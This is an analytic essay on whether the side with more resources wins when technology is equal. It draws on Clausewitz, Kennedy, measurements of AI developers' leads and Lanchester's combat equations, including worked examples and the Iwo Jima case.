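# Does the side with more resources win when technology is equal?

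## The claim and the premises it rests on

The resource-scale claim is that, between actors with equal technology, the one with more resources wins. The actors may be states, alliances or anything else that can field an armed force. Military theorists and historians have argued over versions of this claim for two centuries, mostly about the size of armies and the wealth of the nations behind them. It has come up again in work on artificial intelligence, because AI might one day leave little to invent.

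Suppose two neighbouring states build the same tank to the same standard. One has twenty tank factories and the other ten, and each factory turns out ten tanks a month. If both armies lose 100 tanks a month in the fighting, the smaller state only replaces its losses, while the larger adds 100 tanks every month. After a year the larger has 1,200 more tanks than it began with, and the smaller has the same number as at the start. The larger state can gain this advantage without a brilliant general if the war lasts long enough. A better tank might save the smaller state, but in this example both sides have the same one.

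The Prussian general Clausewitz reasoned from much the same simplification in *On War* in the 1820s. If we ignore a battle's purpose, its circumstances and the courage of the troops, only the number of fighters is left to decide it. Those things matter in real battles, but Clausewitz thought the European armies of his day had become so alike in equipment, organisation and skill that numbers mattered a great deal when they fought each other. In modern European history he counted only two victories over an enemy at least twice as strong, both by Frederick the Great, who beat 80,000 men with about 30,000 at Leuthen and 50,000 with 25,000 at Rossbach. Even Napoleon lost at Leipzig with 160,000 against 280,000. Clausewitz inferred that an advantage of two to one, or somewhat less, would ordinarily be enough to win. His tally is thin evidence because it covers only a handful of famous battles,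 and he excluded Charles XII of Sweden's fight at Narva partly because he hardly considered the Russians of that time Europeans.

The historian Paul Kennedy extended the argument from battles to whole economies in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He wrote of the major great-power wars that "victory has always gone to the side with the greatest material resources", a passage Niall Ferguson quotes in the chapter *Understretch*.

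In most real rivalries, it is hard to isolate the effect of resources because the poorer side can hope to make up for its disadvantage by inventing better technology. Rapid AI progress might remove that option. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops in which AI writes better software for AI, designs better chips, and builds more chips. All three eventually level off. They measure the room left in "effective compute", which counts better software as extra hardware. They estimate that software could add about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and chip design about 6. Building more chips could add about 5 with the energy available on Earth, and another 9 with the sun's entire output.

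These are rough numbers; the one for software is the midpoint of a range from 9 to 17. The mix matters for the resource-scale claim because a rival can learn how to make better software and chip designs, but it must have the energy and materials to make more chips. Once software and chip design can improve no further, the only way to get more computing is to add energy and factories.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes what could happen if one country pulled far ahead on technology. Eventually that country would reach the ultimate limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. But if it had used its lead to take a larger share of resources, above all the solar energy available in space, it would stay ahead, because it would keep that share even after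 the others had the same technology.

### Resource base, conversion, saturation and parity

An actor's resource base is the territory, energy, materials, industry, labour and computing power it can draw on. Some studies define resources more broadly. *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* (Tellis, Bially and colleagues, 2000), a RAND study for the US Army, starts from the traditional measures (population, territory, economic output, natural resources) and adds others, including technology and enterprise. *The Effectiveness of Military Organizations* (Millett, Murray and Watman, 1987) goes further and counts morale and the intellectual qualities of military leaders as resources. Both lists are too broad for this claim. Technology is excluded here because the claim already assumes it is equal. Morale and good generals are also excluded, because if resources included whatever helps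 a side win, the claim would be true by definition.

Resources in this narrower sense are what Tellis and colleagues describe as latent power. Conversion means turning those resources into forces that can be used at a given place and time, and it can go badly even when money is plentiful. Millett and colleagues recount that Italy outspent France on its armed forces from 1935 to 1938, yet the Italian services showed no interest in an aerial torpedo that suited the Mediterranean well. The firm in Fiume that had developed it ended up selling it to the Germans. They also judge that the Finns in the Winter War of 1939–40 and the Germans in 1941–45 got more fighting power out of limited resources than the Soviet Union did, though both lost.

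Technological saturation is the state in which further research yields no militarily useful improvement. When this is true of all technology, not just weapons, it is usually called technological maturity. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes maturity as the point at which society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. Rivals have technological parity when they can build the same things equally well, whether or not technology is still advancing.

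Saturation and parity are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other. Clausewitz's Europe had something close to parity without saturation. Its armies were much alike, but rifles and railways were still to come, and any of the powers might have adopted them before the rest. The country in Forethought's scenario has saturation without parity when it first reaches the limits of technology. Its laboratories have nothing left to discover, while its rivals still have years of copying to do. They may well catch up, because copying is easier than discovering and the leader's technology is no longer advancing, but the leader may also guard what it knows.

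The claim assumes that both sides have equal technology. Technological saturation, the point at which no significant advances remain, matters because it would help that equality last. Until then, two equal rivals may not stay equal for a decade, and the poorer one can always hope to gain an advantage through research.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who believe that the bigger side wins can mean quite different things by it.

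The mildest version of the claim is that more resources raise the odds of winning. This fits the view of power in *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, which compares a resource to a bottle of whisky on a shelf. The bottle can make someone drunk, but whether it does depends on who drinks it and in what company. Occasional victories by poorer states are consistent with this version. To refute it, a critic would have to show that extra resources don't raise the odds of winning on average.

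A bolder version of the claim is that resources predict who wins better than any other single factor. Testing it requires comparing resources with other predictors. The sociologist Collins (2010), in *A Dynamic Theory of Battle Victory and Defeat*, sets out three main theories of military victory, based on material resources, manoeuvre (speed and surprise that stop the enemy from using its forces) and élan (the will to fight harder). Resources could be the best predictor and still predict badly. If the side with more resources won 65 wars out of 100, and no other single measure predicted the winner in more than 60, the claim would be true, but a government that relied on it would be wrong about 35 of the 100.

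The strongest version of the claim is that resources settle the outcome. Kennedy's "always" expresses this version, and a single clear counterexample is enough to damage it. In the same argument, however, Kennedy wrote more cautiously of a very strong correlation, and allowed for geography, morale, alliances, individual folly and battlefield competence. That correlation is with the productive resources each side mobilised, so the comparison starts after states have already converted some of their wealth into military strength, and a state that was rich but slow to arm would count as poor.

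Clausewitz gave great weight to numbers, but he thought the strongest version of the claim, that victory requires superior numbers, was a complete misconception.

### The five premises

Getting from "more factories" to "wins the war" takes several steps, and most statements of the claim leave some of them out. Written in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The rivals reach technological parity.
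2. Each converts its resources into force at a similar rate.
3. Where the forces meet, the larger one wins.
4. The larger side's margin exceeds the defender's advantage and the cost of distance.
5. The destruction of forces settles the war, rather than retaliation, resolve or allies.

If all five premises hold, the side with more resources wins. It may also win when one of them fails. The Soviet Union converted its resources less well than Finland did, but it had so many more that it still prevailed. An objection to a premise therefore removes a reason to believe the conclusion but does not show that it is false. Such objections still matter for the strongest version of the claim, which needs the premises to hold in nearly every war. If each premise held independently in 90 percent of wars, all five would hold together in only about 59 percent.

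The premise of parity would be false if being ahead in technology helped a state get further ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building verifiable limits into AI chips, raises the concern that a state ahead in AI could use it to develop better AI faster and to get ahead in other technologies. In its essay on path-dependence, Forethought expects that even a small lead could soon become decisive during such a take-off. A temporary lead would be enough to decide the outcome if the leader could win, or disarm its rivals, before they caught up.

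The premise about conversion fails if equally equipped rivals still differ more in how efficiently they use their resources than in how much they have. A state with twice the factories but half the efficiency has no advantage. In *Understretch*, Ferguson replies to Kennedy that economic power is "mere potential if it is not harnessed", and that harnessing it takes a readiness to move money from civilian consumption to arms. Kitchen adds that most resources convert poorly from one form of power into another. Equal technology does not by itself remove these differences, since two states can own the same machine tools and run their ministries very differently.

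Regular victories by smaller forces over larger ones with the same weapons would count against the premise that the larger force wins, and Collins offers a mechanism that could produce them. In his model, a battle is decided when an army's organisation breaks down and it stops acting as a unit. Manoeuvre causes this more than firepower does, and most of the loser's casualties come afterwards, when disoriented troops can no longer fight back. At Chancellorsville in 1863, the Confederate general Robert E. Lee answered a flanking march by a larger Union army with a longer one of his own, and routed the Union force. Collins holds that material superiority rarely gives a decisive result unless it goes well beyond three to one. In Lanchester's equations, by contrast, numbers matter a great deal under some kinds of fire. Collins also allows that the richer side can recover from a lost battle by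 fighting on until attrition wears the enemy down, as Ulysses Grant did for the Union with more than three times the South's resources.

The premise about margins is a matter of arithmetic. Let *R* be the larger side's resources divided by the smaller side's, *c* its rate of conversion relative to its opponent's, *s* the share of its force that it can bring to the fighting, and *d* the number of attackers it takes to overcome one defender. If strength grows in simple proportion to numbers, an attack succeeds when

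*R* × *c* × *s* > *d*.

The state with twenty factories has *R* = 2. If it converts resources into force as well as its neighbour (*c* = 1) and loses a fifth of that force to distance (*s* = 0.8), the left side comes to 1.6, which is enough if *d* is 1.5. But Collins reports a military doctrine that attackers need a three-to-one advantage to guarantee success, and at *d* = 3 the state would need 3.75 times its neighbour's resources. With only twice the resources, it could easily hold its own ground but still be unable to take its neighbour's. A proponent of the claim can answer that the three-to-one rule applies at the point of attack, and that a state with a two-to-one advantage overall may be able to mass three to one where it matters. Clausewitz thought this concentration of force was of central importance.

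Evidence that *d* is high, and stays high, would therefore refute this premise for all but the most lopsided pairs of rivals. The current example is Ukraine, where cheap drones and dense sensor coverage have made massed armoured assault ruinously expensive. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes this but regards the general direction of the balance between attack and defence as unsettled. If defence kept such an edge up to and at technological maturity, weaker actors could hold what they had indefinitely. Forethought's essay on path-dependence takes that possibility seriously.

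The last premise is about what ends a war. Kitchen observes that few people would say the United States was weaker than North Vietnam in the 1960s, yet the United States did not get what it fought for. Such cases count against the premise if the stronger side gave up with its forces largely intact because its opponent was willing to endure more. Allies can also undermine the premise by changing, partway through the war, whose resources should be compared.

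Retaliation is the hardest case for the claim. A state that can destroy its enemy's cities even after losing every battle does not need to win any. Kitchen points out that nuclear-armed states have avoided using major force against one another despite serious disputes. That record is consistent with deterrence, although it cannot show what would have happened without the weapons. Deterrence depends on the weapons staying usable, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists the undermining of nuclear deterrents among the dangers of rapid AI progress. If that happened and rivals later had equal technology, the size of the forces they could build would matter more between nuclear powers than it has since 1945.

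## Can technology saturate, and would rivals then be equal?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the best-known argument that invention must eventually run out. He hypothesizes that if people keep doing research, they will in the end obtain every capability the laws of physics allow. He set out this hypothesis, the subject of the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture*, in several works, including *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He defines technological maturity as productivity and control over nature close to the highest that anyone could feasibly achieve.

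If Bostrom's hypothesis is right, rivals cannot keep overtaking each other in technology forever. But the resource-scale claim also requires rivals to have equal technology, and the hypothesis would hold even if only one state reached the limit. It also doesn't specify when the limit would be reached. It depends on research continuing, and a state that expects little further gain might stop funding research before its rival does.

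Estimates of when technology would saturate are mostly guesses. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has argued that a large population of superhuman AIs could invent near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) replies that the timing depends on how hard each technology is to develop, which almost nobody has tried to work out. Progress would probably also be uneven. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, with the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments would gain less, so code-breaking might reach its limits while engineers were still improving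 jet engines.

### Plateaus and proven limits

Weapons have nearly stopped improving before. From the Anglo-Dutch wars of the 1650s until the 1850s, European navies fought their main battles with the ship of the line, a wooden sailing ship that carried two or three decks of guns along each side. Builders made these ships larger and stronger, but so slowly that an old one could still fight alongside new ones. HMS Victory was forty years old when it served as Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar in 1805.

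Rival fleets were also very similar, partly because anyone who captured a ship could copy it. The British took the French 74-gun Invincible in 1747 and later built two ships with the same hull shape. At Trafalgar, the British fleet had three ships of the line captured from the French (Tonnant, Belleisle and Spartiate), and the French had two captured from the British (Berwick and Swiftsure). But the fleets were never identical. Around 1780 the Royal Navy covered its hulls with copper, which kept off weed and shipworm and made the ships faster, and for a few years its enemies had fewer coppered ships.

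The plateau ended largely because of advances made outside the shipyards. Steam engines freed warships from the wind, explosive shells set wooden hulls on fire, and ironmasters learned to roll armour plate. France launched the steam battleship Napoléon in 1850 and the armoured Gloire in 1859. Britain answered with the iron-hulled Warrior in 1860, and the great wooden fleets soon lost most of their value. The 150 years of stability before 1800 had not meant that warships had reached their final form.

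So a long plateau is poor evidence that technology has saturated. It can still keep rivals nearly equal for long enough to fight several wars, which is all the premise of parity requires. But the poorer side has more reason to look for a technology that would end the parity. France had the weaker navy in the 1850s and introduced both new types first, but its lead was short because Britain had the industry to catch up.

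A limit set by mathematics is different, because no later invention can remove it. In November 2026 OpenAI proved such a limit for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training and running today's AI models. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns by the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to share work among the entries that needs only about *n*^2.81 operations, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. It can't be lower, because the answer itself has *n*² entries.

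The true exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI first found a method that reaches this exponent and then proved that no method can beat it. The proof that no method can beat it works by contradiction. Repeatedly using a faster algorithm would shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until it was smaller than a limit OpenAI had proved separately.

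This settles how the work grows as the tables get larger, but two states that both know the theorem could still need very different amounts of work, because an exponent leaves out constant factors. If one state needs 10 × *n*^(9/4) operations and the other 100 × *n*^(9/4), the second does ten times as much work for the same answer. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit construction whose exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as desired, but it also leaves the constant undetermined. If the constant were a million, the new method would take fewer operations than the ordinary one only for tables with more than 100 million rows. Maier therefore expects no change in practical computing.

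Each fixed size also has a lower bound of *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For tables with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, while the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of up to 2,000 times at that size, though nobody knows how much of it is attainable. The bound counts only operations, so one state's chips might still do each operation faster or with less electricity.

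A limit on one method may also matter less than it seems if another method can do the same job. Epoch AI recounts how Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that gunpowder could never carry a rocket into space, because its exhaust leaves too slowly, but that liquid hydrogen and oxygen could. Similarly, a developer who cannot multiply matrices any faster may find an AI design that requires multiplying fewer of them.

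A defender of the resource-scale claim can accept all this and reply that technology need not saturate completely. The remaining gains from research only have to be small compared with the gap in resources. If the best possible improvement to a tank would make it 10 percent more effective, a state with half as many tank factories as its rival will not win by improving its tanks. This reply is reasonable for a technology close to its limits, but it describes AI at present poorly if Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill are even roughly right about how much software can still improve.

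### Why equal knowledge need not mean equal equipment

If research ended and every military had the same technical knowledge, their forces would still differ for years, because armies fight with equipment they have already bought. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers, the last of which Boeing delivered in 1962. Ten years after the final invention, a state that replaces a thirtieth of its equipment each year would still have two-thirds of its old equipment, while a rival that replaces a tenth each year would have replaced all of it. This difference fades with time, and until then it favors the side with more factories, so it does little to weaken the claim that the side with more resources wins when technology is equal.

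Rivals with the same knowledge can also differ in computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If engineers in both countries knew exactly the same things tomorrow, the Americans would still have about seven times as much computing power.

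Secrecy can keep rivals' knowledge unequal, and AI companies already practise it. When METR examined how fast Anthropic's research was going, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records the company's explanation that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

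A country that steals the plans for a rival's weapon may still struggle to match it. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), compare two attempts to copy the leading weapon of the day. Germany had its first battleships of the new type about three years after Britain completed HMS Dreadnought in 1906. China took much longer to field a rival to the American F-22 fighter, despite heavy spending and extensive cyber espionage. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and the Chinese J-20 in 2017, and early J-20s relied on Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Much of the knowledge of how to make them work together is tacit, and hackers cannot steal it because it lies in the experience of engineering teams.

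Two cases cannot establish a general trend, and China has since put its own engines in the J-20. Imitation was slow and expensive, but it worked. The argument against parity is therefore much stronger while technology is still advancing. Once it stops, an imitator can take fifty years to catch up, as long as nobody attacks in the meantime.

Armed forces also have to want the new weapon and reorganise around it. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains the spread of military innovations by how much money and organisational change they require. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. But the Royal Navy saw carriers mainly as support for its battleships, while the American and Japanese navies went further in building a new way of fighting around them. Expensive innovations favour rich states, as the resource-scale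 claim would predict, but innovations that require reorganisation may not, because an old and successful service may have the most to unlearn. This obstacle could remain after technology saturates, because the end of research would not force commanders to change their minds.

### How far apart AI developers are

AI models may spread more easily than fighter aircraft. A model's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without knowing how it was trained. Some developers publish their weights. The time these open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a lead lasts when nobody guards the product.

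By one count that delay is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor had since scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow each day until a better open model is released. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November. Earlier releases had broadly similar lags, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

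The gap looks wider in cybersecurity, which is closer to military use. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI) compares models on a version of Epoch's capability index built for that field. In October 2026, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between the leading closed models of March and April. The best closed models scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some scores rest on only a few tests, so the difference between a gap of three months and one of six or seven may partly reflect noise as well as the subject.

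A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous if defenders are slow to install the repairs they have. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying repairs that programmers had written but that had not yet reached users.

All these measurements compare public models, but the companies have better ones they haven't released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast the leaders are moving. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. A government with access to such models would have a longer lead than one estimated from public models.

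### What a lag of months is worth

Three months is a short time in the life of a fighter aircraft, but its value depends on how much changes in it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers a way to convert one into the other. The measure is the length of the tasks a model can do, counted in the hours a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds half the time. If this length doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

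2^(*L*/*D*).

Mozilla estimates that the lag is about 4.4 months and that the length of tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, so the leader can do tasks 1.74 times as long. If the leader's task length doubled twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, its tasks would be about 3 times as long. If it doubled every month, they would be 21 times as long. So when progress accelerates, the gap in ability grows even if the lag in months stays the same.

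METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI itself, and this kind of feedback could widen a company's lead.

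The followers may speed up too. Mozilla's figures show the tasks that open models can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But if the closed models' doubling time fell by half, to 2.75 months, the gap would widen. METR and Mozilla measured different things, so their figures can't simply be combined to determine whether the gap is closing or widening.

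Resources also affect how fast each side can improve its technology, so the poorer side's chance of catching up through invention depends partly on the resources it lacks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. One reason is that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In her simple model, research labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so discovering improvements twice as fast with the same computing takes four times the labour. By the same formula, a rival with equally productive researchers but a tenth of the computing would make discoveries at about a third of the pace.

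But the lag that matters in war is the time from an invention to its use by an army, which can be far longer than the gap between laboratories. Forethought stresses in its paper on the intelligence explosion that people and institutions would not speed up as much as technology. Tom Davidson has explored what this could mean for defence. If technology advanced thirty times as fast as in recent history and a military took three years to buy anything, its newest equipment would be out of date by the equivalent of about ninety years of progress at the old pace. Davidson suggests that someone with technology 30 to 100 years ahead might defeat the United States with a hundredth of its military spending, or about $10 billion a year against $1 trillion. He has in mind a company, or a faction within the government that bypasses normal purchasing rules.

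If that is possible, a huge advantage in resources could make no difference during the years before saturation. But the hundredth is a guess, and how far better weapons can make up for smaller numbers depends on how the two sides fight. The thirtyfold pace is also much faster than any measured so far. At the doubling METR found, a three-year delay would put a military about six years of progress behind, and only if weapons improved as quickly as AI models do on well-defined tasks. New weapons also need factories and physical tests, which a small group would struggle to hide. And a nuclear bomb with a ninety-year-old design can still be deadly.

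A military could lose its lead to people in its own country who were no better at research and used discoveries it also knew about, because it was slower to buy the results. Davidson proposes speeding up procurement, deliberately delaying technological progress until procurement can keep up, and monitoring more closely for secret weapons projects. Procurement would have to be very fast, because if technology advanced at thirty times the normal pace, even a one-year delay would leave an army with equipment that was out of date by the equivalent of thirty years of normal progress.

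## Numbers and quality in battle: Lanchester's laws

How far better weapons can make up for smaller numbers depends on how the two sides shoot at each other. Mikhail Osipov, a Russian officer, published the arithmetic for this in 1915, and Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer interested in air combat, published his own independent version in 1916. Military analysts still build simulations on their equations, which usually carry only Lanchester's name. The equations give the clearest argument that the larger force wins where two forces meet, and they also show when it would lose.

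### Aimed and unaimed fire

Let *A* and *B* be the number of units on each side. A unit could be a soldier, a tank or a ship. Each of A's units destroys *a* enemy units a day on average, and each of B's destroys *b*. These rates are the lethality coefficients. If everybody can see and shoot at everybody on the other side, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are firing:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

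d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*. Integrating both sides, which means adding up all the small changes since the battle began, shows that

*aA*² − *bB*²

keeps the same value from the first shot to the last. If it starts out positive, B's numbers can fall to zero but A's cannot, so A wins. A force's strength is therefore its lethality times the square of its numbers. This is the square law.

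If units on both sides are equally lethal, a force of 100 that fights a force of 80 to the end has √(100² − 80²) = 60 survivors. The larger force loses only 40 units because its advantage keeps growing. At the start, it destroys 1.25 enemy units for each one it loses. When it is down to 80 units, the enemy has only 53, and the larger force destroys 1.5 for each one it loses.

Artillery firing blindly into a wood works differently. How many enemies it hits depends on how many guns are firing and also on how many enemies are in the wood:

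d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*

The same division now gives *a* d*A* = *b* d*B*, so *aA* − *bB* stays constant. Under this linear law, strength grows in proportion to numbers, and 100 units fighting 80 end with only 20 survivors. The larger force fires more shells, but it also gives the enemy more to hit, and the two effects cancel. Lanchester also derived the law for ancient battles, where a man with a spear could fight only one opponent at a time.

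The two kinds of battle also end differently. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021) gives the full solutions. Under the square law, the losing side runs out of units at a definite time. If 80 units fight 100 and each unit destroys 0.05 enemies a day, this takes 22 days. Under the linear law, the losing side approaches zero but never reaches it, because the last few survivors are so hard to hit.

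A side with a third of its enemy's numbers needs nine times the lethality to match it under the square law, but only three times under the linear law. Panchev and Vitanov (2008) point out in *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* that both armies would be destroyed at exactly nine times, so winning takes a little more. Tom Davidson imagines a small, secret force defeating the United States with a hundredth of its military budget. If the force also had a hundredth of the numbers, its weapons would have to be 100 times as lethal to match US forces under the linear law and 10,000 times as lethal under the square law.

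### How a smaller force can win with the same weapons

Suppose the 100 units arrive as two successive groups of 50. Under the square law, the 80 have 62 units left after beating the first group and 37 after beating the second. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that splitting a force into *N* equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by *N*. Clausewitz's advice to concentrate forces follows from this. Under the linear law, the split makes no difference, and the larger side still finishes with 20 units.

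Narrow ground has a similar effect, because it stops the larger army from using all its weapons at once. If the 100 and the 80 meet in a mountain pass with room for only 20 on each side to fire, the rest wait behind to replace them. Both sides lose units at the same rate until the smaller army has only 20 left and no reserves. The larger army ends with 30 survivors, much closer to the 20 of the linear law than to the 60 of the square law.

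A hidden force can do much better than this. Panchev and Vitanov solve the equations for an ambush, in which one side aims and the other fires blindly. Suppose 1,000 soldiers walk into a wood where each ambusher hits one of them every ten hours, while each soldier shooting into the trees has a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of hitting any given ambusher. Fifty ambushers would then be an even match for the thousand soldiers, and 51 would win, even if both sides carried the same rifle.

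Allies can also be harder to beat than a single army of the same total size. Cangiotti and colleagues extend the linear law to one army fighting several others that do not fight each other. The single army divides its fire among its enemies, while all of them fire at it. To beat two allies with 30 units each, it needs more than 120 units of the same quality, rather than the 61 it would need against a single army of 60. But this assumes that it divides its fire evenly and can't fight one ally alone.

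Lanchester's equations leave out luck, so the side that starts with greater strength always wins. If each casualty is instead a matter of chance, with the odds set by how many units each side has firing, four units beat five about 28 percent of the time. But 80 beat 100 only about 0.5 percent of the time, because the good and bad luck of individual units largely cancels out in a bigger battle.

Some kinds of luck do not cancel out, because a storm or a misread order can affect a whole army at once. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, add to the square law a random element that grows with the size of both forces, so that large battles remain uncertain too. They find that whether an attacker with a given advantage wins depends heavily on each side's lethality and tolerance for losses. However, they assumed the size of the random element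 rather than measuring it in real battles.

None of these ways to win requires better technology, so they would still be available if technology were equal. A defender of the resource-scale claim can reply that the larger army may anticipate them, and can then keep its units together, refuse to enter the wood, and wait for more units to arrive from its factories.

### Adding factories

Both laws begin with a fixed number of units, but in a long war each side replaces its losses. Suppose A builds *p* units a month and B builds *q*. Both sides aim their fire and have the same lethality, *k*:

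d*A*/d*t* = *p* − *kB*

d*B*/d*t* = *q* − *kA*

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap *A* − *B* changes at the rate *p* − *q* + *k*(*A* − *B*). It follows that the quantity

(*A* + *p*/*k*) − (*B* + *q*/*k*)

grows at a rate of *k* times its own size. It never changes sign, and it gets bigger exponentially. The total number of units on both sides, meanwhile, settles towards (*p* + *q*)/*k*. An ever-wider gap inside a limited total must eventually push one side to zero. Writing *A*₀ and *B*₀ for the opening forces, A wins when

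*A*₀ + *p*/*k* > *B*₀ + *q*/*k*.

Each side's factories therefore have the same effect as adding 1/*k* months of output to its opening force, or 20 months when lethality is 0.05 a month.

If, at that lethality, A starts with 60 units and builds 6 a month while B starts with 100 and builds 3, A's total is 60 + 120 = 180 and B's is 100 + 60 = 160. A therefore eventually wins despite starting with a much smaller army. The armies are level at 87 units each after about 22 months, when B's is only an eighth smaller than at the start. B runs out of units after about 50 months, when A has 178.

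If neither side had built anything, B would have won with 80 units left. B would also win if the weapons were deadlier, with a lethality above 0.075 a month. At 0.5 a month, for example, only two months of factory output count toward each side's total, so the totals become 72 for A and 106 for B, and B destroys A's army in about seven weeks.

A side's production matters more than its opening force when it builds more units in a month than that force could destroy in a month (*p* > *kA*₀). A builds 6 units a month and its first 60 can destroy only 3 a month, so it depends mostly on its factories. B builds 3 a month and its opening force can destroy 5, so it depends mostly on the army it already has. A richer but unprepared state should therefore try to prolong the war, and its rival should try to end it quickly.

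Production matters even more under the linear law. If both sides fire blindly and are equally lethal, the gap between them changes by *p* − *q* each month. The side that builds more will eventually pull ahead, whatever it started with. In the example above, A would draw level after 13 months and keep gaining.

These results support the resource-scale claim as long as *p* and *q* reflect the two sides' resources. They also depend on the factories continuing to work. If B captured or bombed half of A's factories on the first day, *p* would drop to 3 and A would lose.

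### Iwo Jima and its missing records

Mathematicians have studied these equations far more than anyone has tested them. A text in the Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) reports "relatively little empirical testing" of the basic idea that losses depend on the size of the forces.

The best-known success is Engel's 1954 study of the battle of Iwo Jima, where American marines took a Japanese island fortress in February and March 1945. The Americans landed 54,000 troops at first, then 6,000 on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. About 21,500 Japanese soldiers fought almost to the last man and got no reinforcements. Engel had daily American casualties from the Marine Corps's official history. For the Japanese, he knew only the starting number and assumed none were left at the end.

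Engel divided total Japanese losses by the sum of the American troops present on each day, which gave 0.0106 Japanese losses per American per day. He used that rate to estimate how many Japanese soldiers remained each day, then calculated in the same way that each Japanese soldier caused 0.0544 American losses per day. The resulting curve of American strength lay close to the real one. Samz (1972), in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, found that revised data also fitted well.

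By these figures, a Japanese defender was about five times as lethal as an American attacker. But the Americans landed 3.4 times as many troops. If those troops had all landed at once, the Japanese would have needed to be 11.5 times as lethal to match them under the square law.

Engel judged the fit by eye and did not try any other law. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, used a computer to measure the fit and test other laws. He scored each fit with R², which is 1 when a model accounts for all the variation in the data. Engel's version and the best square law both scored 0.994, while the best linear law scored 0.90. A "logarithmic" law, in which an army's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's, scored 0.94. Stymfal also tried intermediate laws, simulating more than three billion battles in all, and a wide range of these laws scored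 above 0.99.

So many laws fit mainly because there are no daily figures for the Japanese. A model has to start with 21,500 Japanese soldiers and end with almost none, but it can take any path in between. The American figures are not a hard test either, because their biggest changes are the jumps when reinforcements landed, and Stymfal put those jumps into every model. His score also compares only the shapes of the two curves, so a model that was too low throughout could still do well, and the linear law's curve did run below the real American numbers.

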